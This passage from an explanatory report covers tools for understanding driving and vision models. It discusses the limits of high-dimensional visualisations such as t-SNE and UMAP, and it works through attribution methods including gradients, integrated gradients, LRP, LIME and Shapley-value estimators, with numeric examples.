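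The experiment also included a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it set the price far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't, though one would expect seeing it to help them notice the problem. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

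The likely reason is information overload. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a line of text pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also went back to the first two experiments and found that people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's output, strayed furthest from its predictions and made the largest pricing errors. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it deserves less confidence than the main results, though the pattern appeared in both experiments.

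Fewer features therefore made the model easier to predict, which is a narrower benefit than making it easier to supervise. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations (2020)* is consistent with this distinction, as it found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to tell which of two models was more accurate. The participants were laypeople judging apartments, and trained operators may do better, but a weighted sum of eight familiar quantities is about as simple as a model gets.

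### Charts that keep every dimension

Statisticians have designed several charts that show more than two variables without discarding any. One of these, the scatterplot matrix, has a small panel for every pair of variables. It needs d(d − 1)/2 panels for d variables, which is 190 for 20 variables and 499,500 for 1,000. The 26 million numbers that a nuScenes car records at one moment would need about 340 trillion panels.

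A scatterplot matrix can fail to show a simple rule even when it includes every pair of variables. Suppose a vehicle brakes whenever two detectors disagree, and each detector reports an obstacle half of the time, independently of the other. This rule involves three variables, but each panel shows only two. When braking is plotted against either detector, all four combinations of report and braking are equally common, so the panel shows no relationship.

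A parallel coordinates plot gives each variable a vertical axis and places the axes side by side. Each example becomes a jagged line that crosses every axis at the height of its value. When two neighbouring variables rise together, the lines between them run roughly parallel, and when one rises as the other falls, the lines cross in an X. Alfred Inselberg developed the method from 1977 onwards, and one use was avoiding collisions between aircraft. But the reader sees only the relationships between neighbouring axes. A plot of 20 variables shows 19 of the 190 pairs, so showing them all takes at least ten plots, each with the axes in a different order. Showing every pair of 1,000 variables takes at least 500 plots. The plot also becomes unreadable with several thousand examples, because their lines merge into a solid band.

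The statistician David Andrews proposed in 1972 to turn each example into a smooth curve. For an example with values x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the curve is

f(t) = x₁/√2 + x₂ sin t + x₃ cos t + x₄ sin 2t + x₅ cos 2t + …

for t from −π to π. This keeps distances exactly: the squared gap between two curves, added up over the whole range of t, is π times the squared distance between the two examples. Similar examples therefore have similar curves. But every point on a curve mixes all the variables, so a reader can't recover any single one by eye, even with ten of them. The order also matters, because the first variables shape the broad waves that people notice and the last ones only add ripples.

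The number of pixels sets a limit for all three charts. The table assumes a screen of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels.

| Chart | 20 variables | 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Scatterplot matrix | 190 panels, each about 209 pixels wide | 499,500 panels, each about 4 pixels wide |
| Parallel coordinates | axes 202 pixels apart | axes less than 4 pixels apart |
| Andrews plot | up to 10 waves across the screen | up to 500 waves, less than 8 pixels each |

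A scatterplot matrix runs out of space before a parallel coordinates plot does. With 100 variables, the matrix has 4,950 panels, each about 41 pixels wide, while the parallel axes would still be 39 pixels apart. A patient reader can probably cope with 20 variables in either chart, but 1,000 would be unreadable on any screen.

### Projections that keep variance or distance

The alternative is a projection, which draws each example as one point in two or three dimensions instead of showing every variable. Projection methods differ in what they are designed to preserve.

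Principal component analysis, or PCA, preserves as much of the variance as a flat projection can. The program first subtracts each variable's mean. It then finds the direction in which the points spread out most, followed by the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first. An example's positions along these two directions are its coordinates on the map. If λ₁, λ₂, … λ_d are the variances along all d such directions, from largest to smallest, the map keeps a share of

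(λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d).

For 1,000 independent variables with equal variance, this is 2/1,000, or 0.2 percent. (In a finite sample it comes out slightly higher, because the program also finds chance patterns.)

Real variables are correlated, so PCA usually does better than that. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), two components kept 6.6 percent of the variance for Wikipedia paragraphs that a language model had each turned into 768 numbers, and 5.8 percent for human genomes with 54,000 features. They kept about 49 percent for two sets of brain cells, but only of the variance that remained after an earlier step had reduced tens of thousands of genes to 50 components.

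A flat projection like PCA never moves points farther apart, so two points that are far apart on the map are at least that far apart in the data. But two points that overlap on the map may differ in a component it leaves out. In the genome map, some populations overlapped in the first two components and separated in the third. The components with the most variance are not necessarily the ones that matter. In road images, the first component would probably be something like overall brightness, which has little to do with whether a child is on the road.

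Random projection doesn't look at the data at all. The program draws k random directions, multiplies each example's list of numbers by each of them, and divides by √k. On average, squared distances then come out right. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which goes back to a proof from 1984, gives a number of directions that is enough to get every distance nearly right. For n points, a common version is

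k ≥ 8 ln(n) / ε²,

where ε is the largest relative error in any squared distance. For 10,000 points and an error of 10 percent, this is 8 × 9.21 / 0.01, or about 7,400 dimensions.

The number of original dimensions does not appear in the formula. A program that compares camera images of 4.3 million numbers each could therefore use 7,400 numbers per image instead, but that is still far more dimensions than a person can view. The bound gives a sufficient number of dimensions, and a particular dataset may need fewer, but two is far too few in general. With two random directions, the ratio of the projected squared distance to the true one follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The chance that the projected squared distance is within 10 percent of the true one is e^(−0.9) − e^(−1.1), or about 7 percent. About one pair of points in ten shrinks to less than a tenth of its true squared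 distance.

### Maps of neighbours

Since a flat map can't preserve all distances, the most popular methods try to preserve only the short ones. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), from 2008, starts by turning distances into probabilities. For example i, the program gives every other example j the value

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²),

where the sum runs over all examples except i. Near neighbours get most of the probability. The user chooses a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that each example should have, and the program adjusts the width σ_i to match it. In a crowded region the width is small, and in a sparse one it is large. The program then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of examples, which gives one value p_ij per pair.

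Each example also has a point y_i on the map, and the program calculates a similar probability from the distances there:

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)^(−1) / (the same quantity summed over all pairs).

This function falls off more slowly with distance than the first one, which leaves room on the map for examples that are only moderately alike. Finally, the program moves the points step by step to reduce

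Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

A pair of true neighbours that lie far apart on the map has a high p and a low q, so it adds a lot to this sum. A pair of dissimilar examples has a p near zero and adds almost nothing, so their exact distance on the map hardly matters.

UMAP, from 2018, works on the same principle. It links every example to its nearest neighbours (15 by default), then moves the points until the layout settles, with linked points attracting each other and all points repelling each other. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP's clusters are more compact than t-SNE's because its attraction is stronger. Both methods can produce different layouts from different starting positions.

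### False clusters and hidden outliers

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that well-separated clusters on such a map don't always represent distinct kinds of example, although readers naturally assume they do. Their argument uses the first formula above. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels, so the probabilities and the map stay the same.

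Suppose that squared distances are 1 within each of two clusters and 9 between them, so that points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same one. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance gives 1,001 and 1,009, and the ratio of the distances falls from 3 to 1.004. The clusters are now barely distinct, but t-SNE draws the same two separate groups for both datasets. Bergam and colleagues prove that even a perfectly clustered map can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. They also built a weakly clustered dataset whose map was almost indistinguishable from that of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells.

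Independent noise of variance s² in each of d sensor readings adds about 2ds² to every squared distance, which is nearly the same as adding a constant. t-SNE is unaffected by this shared amount, so it can find clusters in noisy data, but for the same reason its maps can't show how strong those clusters are. When de Bodt and colleagues mapped the Wikipedia paragraphs, t-SNE and UMAP separated topics such as video games and mathematics, while multidimensional scaling, an older method designed to reproduce all distances, produced only a fuzzy blob.

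When all distances are nearly equal, small differences between them determine the whole map. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the distances in several ways by no more than about 1 percent, and got strikingly different maps. They could also destroy a map of two true clusters by adding a single point at the centre of the data. In high dimensions, the centre is closer to every example than the examples are to each other (by a factor of about √2 for the normal readings in the previous section), so the new point becomes every example's nearest neighbour.

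Outliers may be a more serious problem for safety. Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE map can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, whatever the data. In their experiments, the map often placed distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. If an engineer is looking for the one strange scene in a million kilometres of driving, the map might put it in the middle of a group of motorway scenes.

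These proofs mostly concern datasets built to mislead, and the impostors preserve the order of each example's neighbours, which is what t-SNE is meant to show. Earlier proofs established that t-SNE does separate round, well-separated clusters. But problems also appear with ordinary data. *Why Can't I See My Clusters? (2025)* ran UMAP twice on the same data with the same default settings, and only one run placed part of one class in the middle of another. *EmbedOR (2025)* tested 25,000 pictures of digits and clothing and found that UMAP sometimes separated examples that were close together. According to *Cluster and then Embed (2025)*, methods that separate clusters well tend to distort the distances between them, so the positions and sizes of clusters on the map may mean little.

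Even a better algorithm could not avoid all of these losses. Suppose a scene has 20 neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. On a flat map, all 20 have to lie within some distance r of the scene and more than r from one another. Only five can fit, because any two of them must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the scene. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, extend this idea to whole networks of neighbours. They show that for most possible networks, the number of dimensions has to grow with the logarithm of the number of points, even if the map may confuse some neighbours with non-neighbours. They also cite an older result that exact maps in ordinary space need at least n/15 dimensions for nearly all networks of n points, or 667 dimensions for 10,000 points.

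However, "most possible networks" are close to random, unlike real scenes. Chains and rings of neighbours fit on a flat map, and data with a low intrinsic dimension may resemble them. The proofs show that no method works for all data, but they don't establish how wrong the map of a particular dataset is.

### Why people still use them

De Bodt and colleagues, who include a creator of UMAP, accept that the distortions are unavoidable but still defend the maps. They argue that a map, like a microscope, is a tool for exploration that suggests hypotheses to test by other means. In their own work, maps revealed clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. Other maps exposed duplicated samples and wrong labels, which are hard to find with tests that someone must think of in advance.

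This seems right to the extent that people follow its conditions. De Bodt and colleagues advise against running further calculations, such as cluster searches, on a two-dimensional map, and against using one to support definitive statements about the data. They recommend comparing several methods, since each preserves something different. In their tests, t-SNE kept the most nearest neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling matched the overall distances best. They also admit that visual impressions can mislead and are hard to overcome. The few existing user studies suggest that people treat the methods as black boxes and prefer maps with clearly separated classes, which are the maps most likely to exaggerate that separation.

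An engineer could use such a map to sort through a fleet's recordings of hard braking. If 40 of them cluster together, the engineer can open them and check whether they have something in common, such as water on a lens. This takes a few minutes, so little time is lost if they have nothing in common.

### From similarity to influence

Even an accurate map of scenes shows only which scenes resemble each other, not why the vehicle braked, because it is calculated from the inputs without the decision. If one vehicle brakes according to f = 3a + b and another according to the closing speed a alone, the same recordings produce the same map for both. Colouring each point by the vehicle's decision can show that braking is common in one region, but the scenes there share many properties, and any of them could be the reason.

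The axes of t-SNE and UMAP have no meaning of their own, so it is not obvious why a scene lies where it does on the map. *FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that attributes a point's position to the original features. The method works with any projection because it needs only the original data and the finished map.

For a given example, FADEx finds its nearest neighbours in the original data, typically about 10 percent of the dataset. It then fits a linear rule that uses the differences in features between the example and each neighbour to predict how far apart they are on the map and in which direction, giving closer neighbours more weight. The result is a table J with two rows, one for each map coordinate, and one column per feature. Each column can be drawn as an arrow showing how the example would move on the map if that feature rose slightly.

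To get a single score per feature, FADEx uses singular value decomposition, which finds the two directions in feature space, v₁ and v₂, that affect the position most, and the factors λ₁ and λ₂ by which the map stretches them. The score of feature j, with value x_j, is

φ_j = |v₁ⱼ x_j| + (λ₂/λ₁) · |v₂ⱼ x_j|.

The larger factor, λ₁, also measures distortion. The map stretches the neighbourhood if λ₁ is above 1 and shrinks it if λ₁ is below 1.

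FADEx scores depend on where each feature has its zero, just as contributions depend on a baseline. In the toy example, suppose a map moves a scene three units to the right for each unit of closing speed and one unit up for each lidar point. For the scene with a = 1 and b = 10, the closing speed scores 1 and the lidar count scores 10/3, or about 3.3. If the lidar count is instead measured from the 9 points seen in ordinary traffic, its value is 1 and its score falls to 0.33. Closing speed then ranks higher, even though the map hasn't changed.

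Meneses and colleagues tested FADEx on artificial data with 12 features and three clusters, each distinguished by its own four features. FADEx scored the right four highest in every cluster. The researchers also removed the 15 highest-scoring of 64 features from images of handwritten zeros and redrew the map, and the cluster of zeros largely dissolved. Removing the features that a rival method, ClusterShapley, scored highest had a similar effect, while removing those chosen by two other methods disrupted the cluster less. The distortion measure agreed less consistently with a standard one, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.92 across seven datasets and two projection methods.

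The linear rule is an approximation and requires the map to be smooth around the example. When the data has more than 50 features, FADEx first uses PCA to reduce the number of dimensions in the neighbourhood. Meneses and colleagues acknowledge that the scores become less reliable if PCA distorts the neighbourhood.

Their last case study used 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs. An image-recognition network turned each photograph into 512 numbers, and t-SNE drew the map. One cat appeared among the dogs, and FADEx traced its position mainly to features of the legs. Two small groups at the edge of the map contained both cats and dogs, and the influential features in those groups were wire fences and grids. The fence explains why t-SNE put those pictures together, but a network can distinguish the cat from the dog without using the fence. Meneses and colleagues note that the important features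 seem to match those the network uses for its decisions, but they leave confirmation to later research.

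## How is the influence of each input calculated?

To find out whether a network relied on a cat's legs or on the wire fence in front of the cat, an engineer has to attribute the network's decision to parts of its input. Some methods use slopes or intermediate values from inside the network. Others hide parts of the input and run the model again, which doesn't require access to its internals. Both kinds of method explain a single number. A planner may output a whole path, so the engineer first has to choose a number to explain, such as the braking force at one moment. Here, F(x) is that number and x_i is the value of input i.

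### Gradients

The gradient is the list of slopes ∂F/∂x_i, one per input. A program computes all of them in one backward pass, going through the network from output to input and multiplying the slopes of the layers. This takes about as long as a few ordinary runs of the network, however many inputs there are. A heat map of the slopes shows how sensitive the output is to each input. Multiplying each slope by its input value, a method called "gradient × input", gives a rough estimate of that input's contribution.

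Gradients typically miss an input's influence when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. If x is the strength of the lidar evidence for an obstacle and x = 2, the evidence has raised the output from 0 to 1, but the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns the evidence no influence. A network that is already certain about an obstacle may well be in such a flat region.

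In deep networks, the slopes also jump around between almost identical inputs, which makes the heat maps noisy. SmoothGrad averages the slopes over many copies of the input with random noise added, at the cost of one backward pass per copy. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model. The map is cleaner, but it describes a slightly different model from the one in the car. (If the program averages absolute values instead, the result is not the gradient of any blurred model.)

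Grad-CAM avoids pixel noise by stopping at a late layer. An image network of the convolutional type represents a picture as a stack of coarse grids A^k, each recording where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the output's slope over each grid to get a weight α_k, and then draws

max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k).

In ResNet-50, a common network for images of 224 × 224 pixels, the last grids have 7 × 7 positions, so each position represents 32 × 32 pixels. The map is smooth and easy to read, but it can't separate a cyclist's hand signal from the rest of the cyclist. The averaging can also highlight places the network didn't use.

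### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan deal with flat regions by adding up the slopes on the way from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline x′ is often a black image. The score of input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In practice, a program makes a series of images that fade from the baseline to the real image, computes the gradient for each, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the real image and the baseline. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the model's output for the real image minus its output for the baseline. This is because the gradient times the change in the inputs gives the change in output at each small step, and these changes add up to the total difference.

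The influences assigned to the inputs should add up to the change in output, so their sum is a useful check on the arithmetic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example F(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with x = 1 and a baseline of 0. The output rises by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the plain gradient misses nearly all of the rise. Averaging the slopes at 20 evenly spaced points gives 0.874, which is 12 percent too low. Using 50 points gives 0.944, and 300 gives 0.985. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5 percent, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise increasing the number of steps until the sum is close to the change in output.

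They also found a fault in a chemistry model this way. Several atoms in a molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours, because the network's design didn't properly mix information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

The scores can add up correctly without producing a sensible map. The formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, which is zero for a black pixel when the baseline is black, so the pixels of a pedestrian's black coat get a score of zero, however much the network relied on them. The half-faded images may also be unlike anything the network saw in training. Some variants follow a different path, for example from a blurred image to a sharp one. Their scores still add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the two endpoints, but they are divided differently among the inputs.

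The mathematical argument for the straight route is that it is the only single route that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same part in the model and have the same values. But claims that integrated gradients is the only acceptable method were too strong. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others had found counterexamples, and they give four new sets of conditions, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a restricted class of methods.

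*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) gives a bound on how much the choice of method can matter. It considers every method whose scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), that gives zero to inputs the model ignores, and that gives a sum of models the sum of their scores. For a smooth model, any such method gives each input i the model's slope along that input times (x_i − x′_i), plus a remainder. If the scores also change smoothly with the model, the total size of the remainder is at most L · d · M / 2, where d is the number of inputs, M is the model's greatest curvature and L measures how strongly the scores respond to changes in the model. For a linear model, M is zero and all these methods agree. But the bound grows with d, so for an image of 150,528 numbers it is too loose to be useful unless the model is almost linear.

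### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the output as a quantity to hand back through the network. Each unit passes its share, or relevance, to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j, with z_ij = x_i w_ij,

where w_ij is the weight between unit i and unit j. If the toy braking rule, with its contributions of 3 and 10, were one unit inside a larger network and received a relevance of 2.6, it would pass 3/13 of that to the closing speed and 10/13 to the lidar points, or 0.6 and 2.0. A single backward pass covers the whole network, so LRP is about as cheap as a gradient.

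Dividing relevance in proportion to each input's contribution produces extreme shares when the contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, the denominator is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 is split into shares of 50 and −49. A common remedy is to add a small constant ε to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to 25 and −24.5, but they add up to only 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. Another rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Practitioners often combine several rules in one network, and the heat map depends on which rule they use where.

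With some methods, an input's score also depends on how the network does the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that give the same output for every input. One subtracts 1 from an input before a unit that cuts off negative values, and the other subtracts it afterwards. LRP gave the two networks different scores, and so did DeepLIFT, a related method that passes back differences from a baseline. Gradients and integrated gradients give both networks the same scores because they depend only on the function that the network computes.

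### Hiding parts of the input

Suppose a detector with a camera (C), lidar (L) and radar (R) reports the following confidence that a pedestrian is ahead, depending on which sensors it can use.

| None | C | L | R | C, L | C, R | L, R | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Occlusion is the simplest way to use such numbers. It removes one feature from the full input and records the drop:

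score of p = F(x) − F(x without p).

Here the camera gets 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, the lidar 0.4 and the radar 0.1. The scores add up to 0.8 rather than 0.9 because the camera and the lidar partly duplicate each other, so either can partly replace the other. If they duplicated each other completely, both would score zero.

A program slides a grey patch across the image and runs the model at each position. A 1600 × 900 image from nuScenes takes 576 runs with patches of 50 × 50 pixels side by side, or 13,416 if the patch moves ten pixels at a time. The patch size limits what the method can find. If the model still recognises a pedestrian with any 50 × 50 piece covered, every part of the pedestrian gets a low score.

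Random masking hides many parts of an image at once. *RISE* (2018) introduced the best-known version, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sets out its steps. The program draws a coarse grid, switches each cell on or off at random, enlarges the grid to the size of the image while softening the cells' edges, and shifts it slightly. It multiplies the image by the resulting mask, runs the model, and repeats with new masks. If the soft edges are ignored, a pixel's score is the average output over the masks that left it visible. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) points out that this method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with any vision model.

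With each of the three sensors on half of the time, the method gives scores of 0.65 for the camera, 0.70 for the lidar and 0.525 for the radar. A sensor with no effect would score 0.475, the average output over all eight combinations, so the radar has much less influence than the other two even though its score is close to theirs. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. The scores are also estimates based on random masks. If outputs vary between masks by about 0.3, as they do here, 4,000 masks leave a typical error of 0.007 per pixel, and halving that error takes 16,000 masks.

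### Local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replace the model near one input with a simpler one that people can read. Their method, LIME, works as follows for an image:

1. Divide the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels.
2. Grey out random sets of segments and run the model on each altered image.
3. Give each altered image a weight e^(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original.
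4. Choose a small number of segments, such as ten, and fit a weighted sum of them to the model's outputs.

Each input's score is its coefficient in that weighted sum. In 2016, computing an explanation from 5,000 altered inputs took less than three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but explaining how Google's Inception network classified one image took about ten minutes.

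One text classifier distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

The width σ determines which inputs count as near, and no rule sets its value. If σ is so large that all eight sensor combinations count equally, the best-fitting line gives 0.35 for the camera, 0.45 for the lidar and 0.10 for the radar. If σ is very small, only the full input and the three cases with one sensor missing matter, and the scores become 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, as in occlusion. If the model's output curves sharply near the input, there may be no line that fits at all. Choosing the altered inputs at random also adds error, so two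 runs can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users shouldn't overlook such uncertainty in the explanation.

### Shapley values

Occlusion measures how much a sensor adds to the model's output when all the other sensors are already included. The Shapley value averages how much the sensor adds over every order in which the sensors can be included, which is six orders for three sensors. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings.

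| Order of arrival | Camera adds | Lidar adds | Radar adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, L, R | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C, R, L | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| L, C, R | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| L, R, C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| R, C, L | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| R, L, C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.35** | **0.45** | **0.10** |

For example, in the order L, C, R, the lidar raises the confidence from 0 to 0.5, the camera raises it to 0.8, and the radar raises it to 0.9. Every row adds up to 0.9, so the averages do too.

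A program can skip the orders and work with sets. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in S are present, and |S| the number of features in S. With d features in total,

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the camera,

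φ_C = ⅓(0.4 − 0) + ⅙(0.8 − 0.5) + ⅙(0.5 − 0.1) + ⅓(0.9 − 0.6) = 0.35.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The scores add up to the total, features with interchangeable effects get equal scores, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and when two games are added together, so are their scores. The proof breaks any table of values into simple pieces, each of which adds a fixed amount only when every member of a certain group is present. In the sensor example, the pieces are 0.4 for the camera, 0.5 for the lidar, 0.1 for the radar, and −0.1 for having both camera and lidar. The conditions require each piece to be split equally among the members of its group. The camera and the lidar therefore each lose 0.05 for their overlap, which again gives them scores of 0.35 and 0.45.

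### The cost of exact values

Three sensors have 2³ = 8 combinations, and each additional feature doubles the number. Fifty image segments have about 1.1 × 10^15 combinations, so a computer that ran the model on a thousand of them a second would need roughly 36,000 years for one decision. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general. Nobody knows a fast method for all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

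| Features | Runs for exact values | Runs for 100 sampled orders | Gradient passes for integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 squares of an image | 65,536 | 1,600 | 20 to 300 |
| 50 segments | 10^15 | 5,000 | 20 to 300 |
| 1,000 segments | 10^301 | 100,000 | 20 to 300 |
| 150,528 pixel values | 10^45,313 | 15 million | 20 to 300 |

**Sampling** uses a random selection of orders instead of all of them. Going through d features in one order takes about d runs and gives one estimate for every feature. The error is random, and its typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the example, the camera adds 0.3 or 0.4 with equal probability, so the typical error is 0.01 with 25 orders and 0.001 with 2,500.

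**Weighted regression** makes better use of each run. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) showed that LIME's line-fitting gives exact Shapley values if the program uses every combination, makes the line match the outputs for the empty and the full set, and weights a combination of k features by

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k)),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. This method is KernelSHAP. With three sensors, all six partial combinations have the same weight. The scores 0.35, 0.45 and 0.10 match two of the six confidences exactly and miss the other four by 0.05, and no other scores with a sum of 0.9 fit better. With 50 segments, a combination that shows a single segment has a weight of 0.02, and one that shows 25 has a weight of about 6 × 10^(−16), because there are so many of those.

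KernelSHAP saves time by fitting the line to a small sample of combinations, and its remaining error comes from the combinations left out. An early version in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) was much more accurate than estimates from sampled orders on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used only 3 of its 100 features.

Adding the opposite of every sampled combination improves the estimate further. If one run gives the model only the camera data, another gives it only the lidar and radar data. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove why this helps. Every order of arrival has a reverse. If S is the set of features that come before feature i in one order, the remaining features come before i in the reverse. Adding up what i contributes in the two orders leaves only differences between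 the outputs for a set and for its opposite. Any part of the output that is the same for both cancels, so an estimator need not model it.

Their method, OddSHAP, first fits a collection of decision trees to the sampled runs to find which groups of features matter jointly, then includes those groups in the regression. They compared it with other estimators on 30 predictions from each of eight models, using about 100 runs per feature. The table shows the mean squared error for two of the models, with columns on different scales.

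| Estimator | Image in 16 squares, 1,705 runs | Crime statistics, 101 features, 11,126 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled orders | 0.00012 | 2.7 |
| Weighted regression (an improved KernelSHAP) | 0.000035 | 0.75 |
| Exact values of a fitted tree model | 0.000046 | 5.3 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000013 | 0.13 |

Fitting a tree model as a stand-in and reading the scores off it worked well on the image but was worse than plain sampling on the crime data. The stand-in has a systematic error that more runs may not remove. A version that corrects for this error slightly beat OddSHAP on the image. Another estimator needed fewer runs because it assumed that five or more features never act jointly. It was very accurate on most of the tree models but much less so on the two deep networks, where such joint effects were common. Results on tabular data may therefore not hold for a camera network.

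**Gradient** methods don't test combinations of features. Integrated gradients, the continuous counterpart of the Shapley value, moves all the features together from baseline to input instead of switching them on one by one. The number of passes through the model therefore doesn't depend on the number of features. When features interact, the result can differ from the Shapley value, and adding more steps doesn't remove that difference.

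**Model-specific shortcuts** use the structure of one kind of model. TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for collections of decision trees in a number of steps proportional to T · L · D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D their depth. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 1.2 million steps. TreeSHAP has no sampling error, but the user still has to choose between two definitions of an absent feature, which give different results for correlated features. DeepSHAP, the fast equivalent for deep networks, passes contributions backwards much as DeepLIFT does and generally gives only approximate values.

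### Grouping pixels and points

The usual way to reduce the computation is to group the inputs into fewer features. In their image test, Fumagalli and colleagues treated each picture as a 4 × 4 grid of squares, so 65,536 runs were enough to calculate the exact answer. LIME's superpixels also group pixels, but they follow the outlines in the picture. For a lidar sweep, a program can group neighbouring points into clusters or cells of space.

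The result cannot show the influence of anything smaller than a segment. If a 1600 × 900 camera image is divided into a 4 × 4 grid, each cell has 90,000 pixels. A child who covers 2,000 pixels takes up about 2 percent of one cell, and a high score for that cell does not show whether the network responded to the child or to the parked car next to it. Superpixels can merge a dark coat with the shadow behind it, so the two share one score.

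Some properties belong to the whole image rather than to any one segment. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Greying out one segment leaves the tone of the rest unchanged, so no set of segments can express the reason for the label. A driving network that slows down because the whole image is hazy would be hard to explain for the same reason.

Grouping can change the scores of features outside the group. Suppose a vehicle brakes only if three signals are all present. By symmetry, each signal gets a Shapley value of ⅓. If an engineer merges two of them into one feature, the merged feature and the third signal count equally, so each gets ½. The third signal's score has risen although neither the model nor the scene has changed.

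An alternative is to calculate a score for each pixel first and then add up the scores in each region. XRAI does this with integrated gradients and then divides each region's total by its area, which can change the ranking. If a stretch of road with 100,000 pixels has a total of 0.2 and a brake light with 200 pixels has a total of 0.1, the road ranks first by total, but the brake light has 250 times the score per pixel. Both rankings are correct, but a heat map usually shows only one.

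A program can also start with large segments and then divide them. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier methods for language models that start with paragraphs and then divide them into sentences or words. If a program divides only the segments with high scores, it avoids most of the runs, but it will miss a segment in which one part strongly favours braking and another opposes it equally strongly.

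### Thousands of features

Recent work has made it practical to calculate the influence of much finer segments of the input, provided the model behaves simply enough. Kang and colleagues look for influential groups of features as well as single ones. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier framework for this was limited to about 20 features. With 1,000 features there are 166 million groups of three, so checking each one isn't feasible.

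SPEX uses a technique from error-correcting codes, which can locate a few wrong bits in a long message without testing every possibility. It writes the model's response to masks as a sum of patterns, each depending on one group of features, and assumes that only a few patterns matter. It then chooses the masks so that each important pattern leaves a recognisable trace in the outputs. For d features, this requires about 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂(d) runs of the model, or some 38,000 for 1,000 features. If each run takes ten milliseconds and they are done one at a time, the analysis takes more than six minutes, which is acceptable for an engineer but too slow for an operator.

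On long texts, SPEX predicted a language model's response to new masks up to 20 percent better than methods that score features one at a time. For a question about a 128-sentence text, the strongest group of three sentences it found was exactly the set that human annotators had marked as necessary. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if many groups matter. They experimented mainly on text, and a driving network's response to a street scene may not depend on so few patterns.

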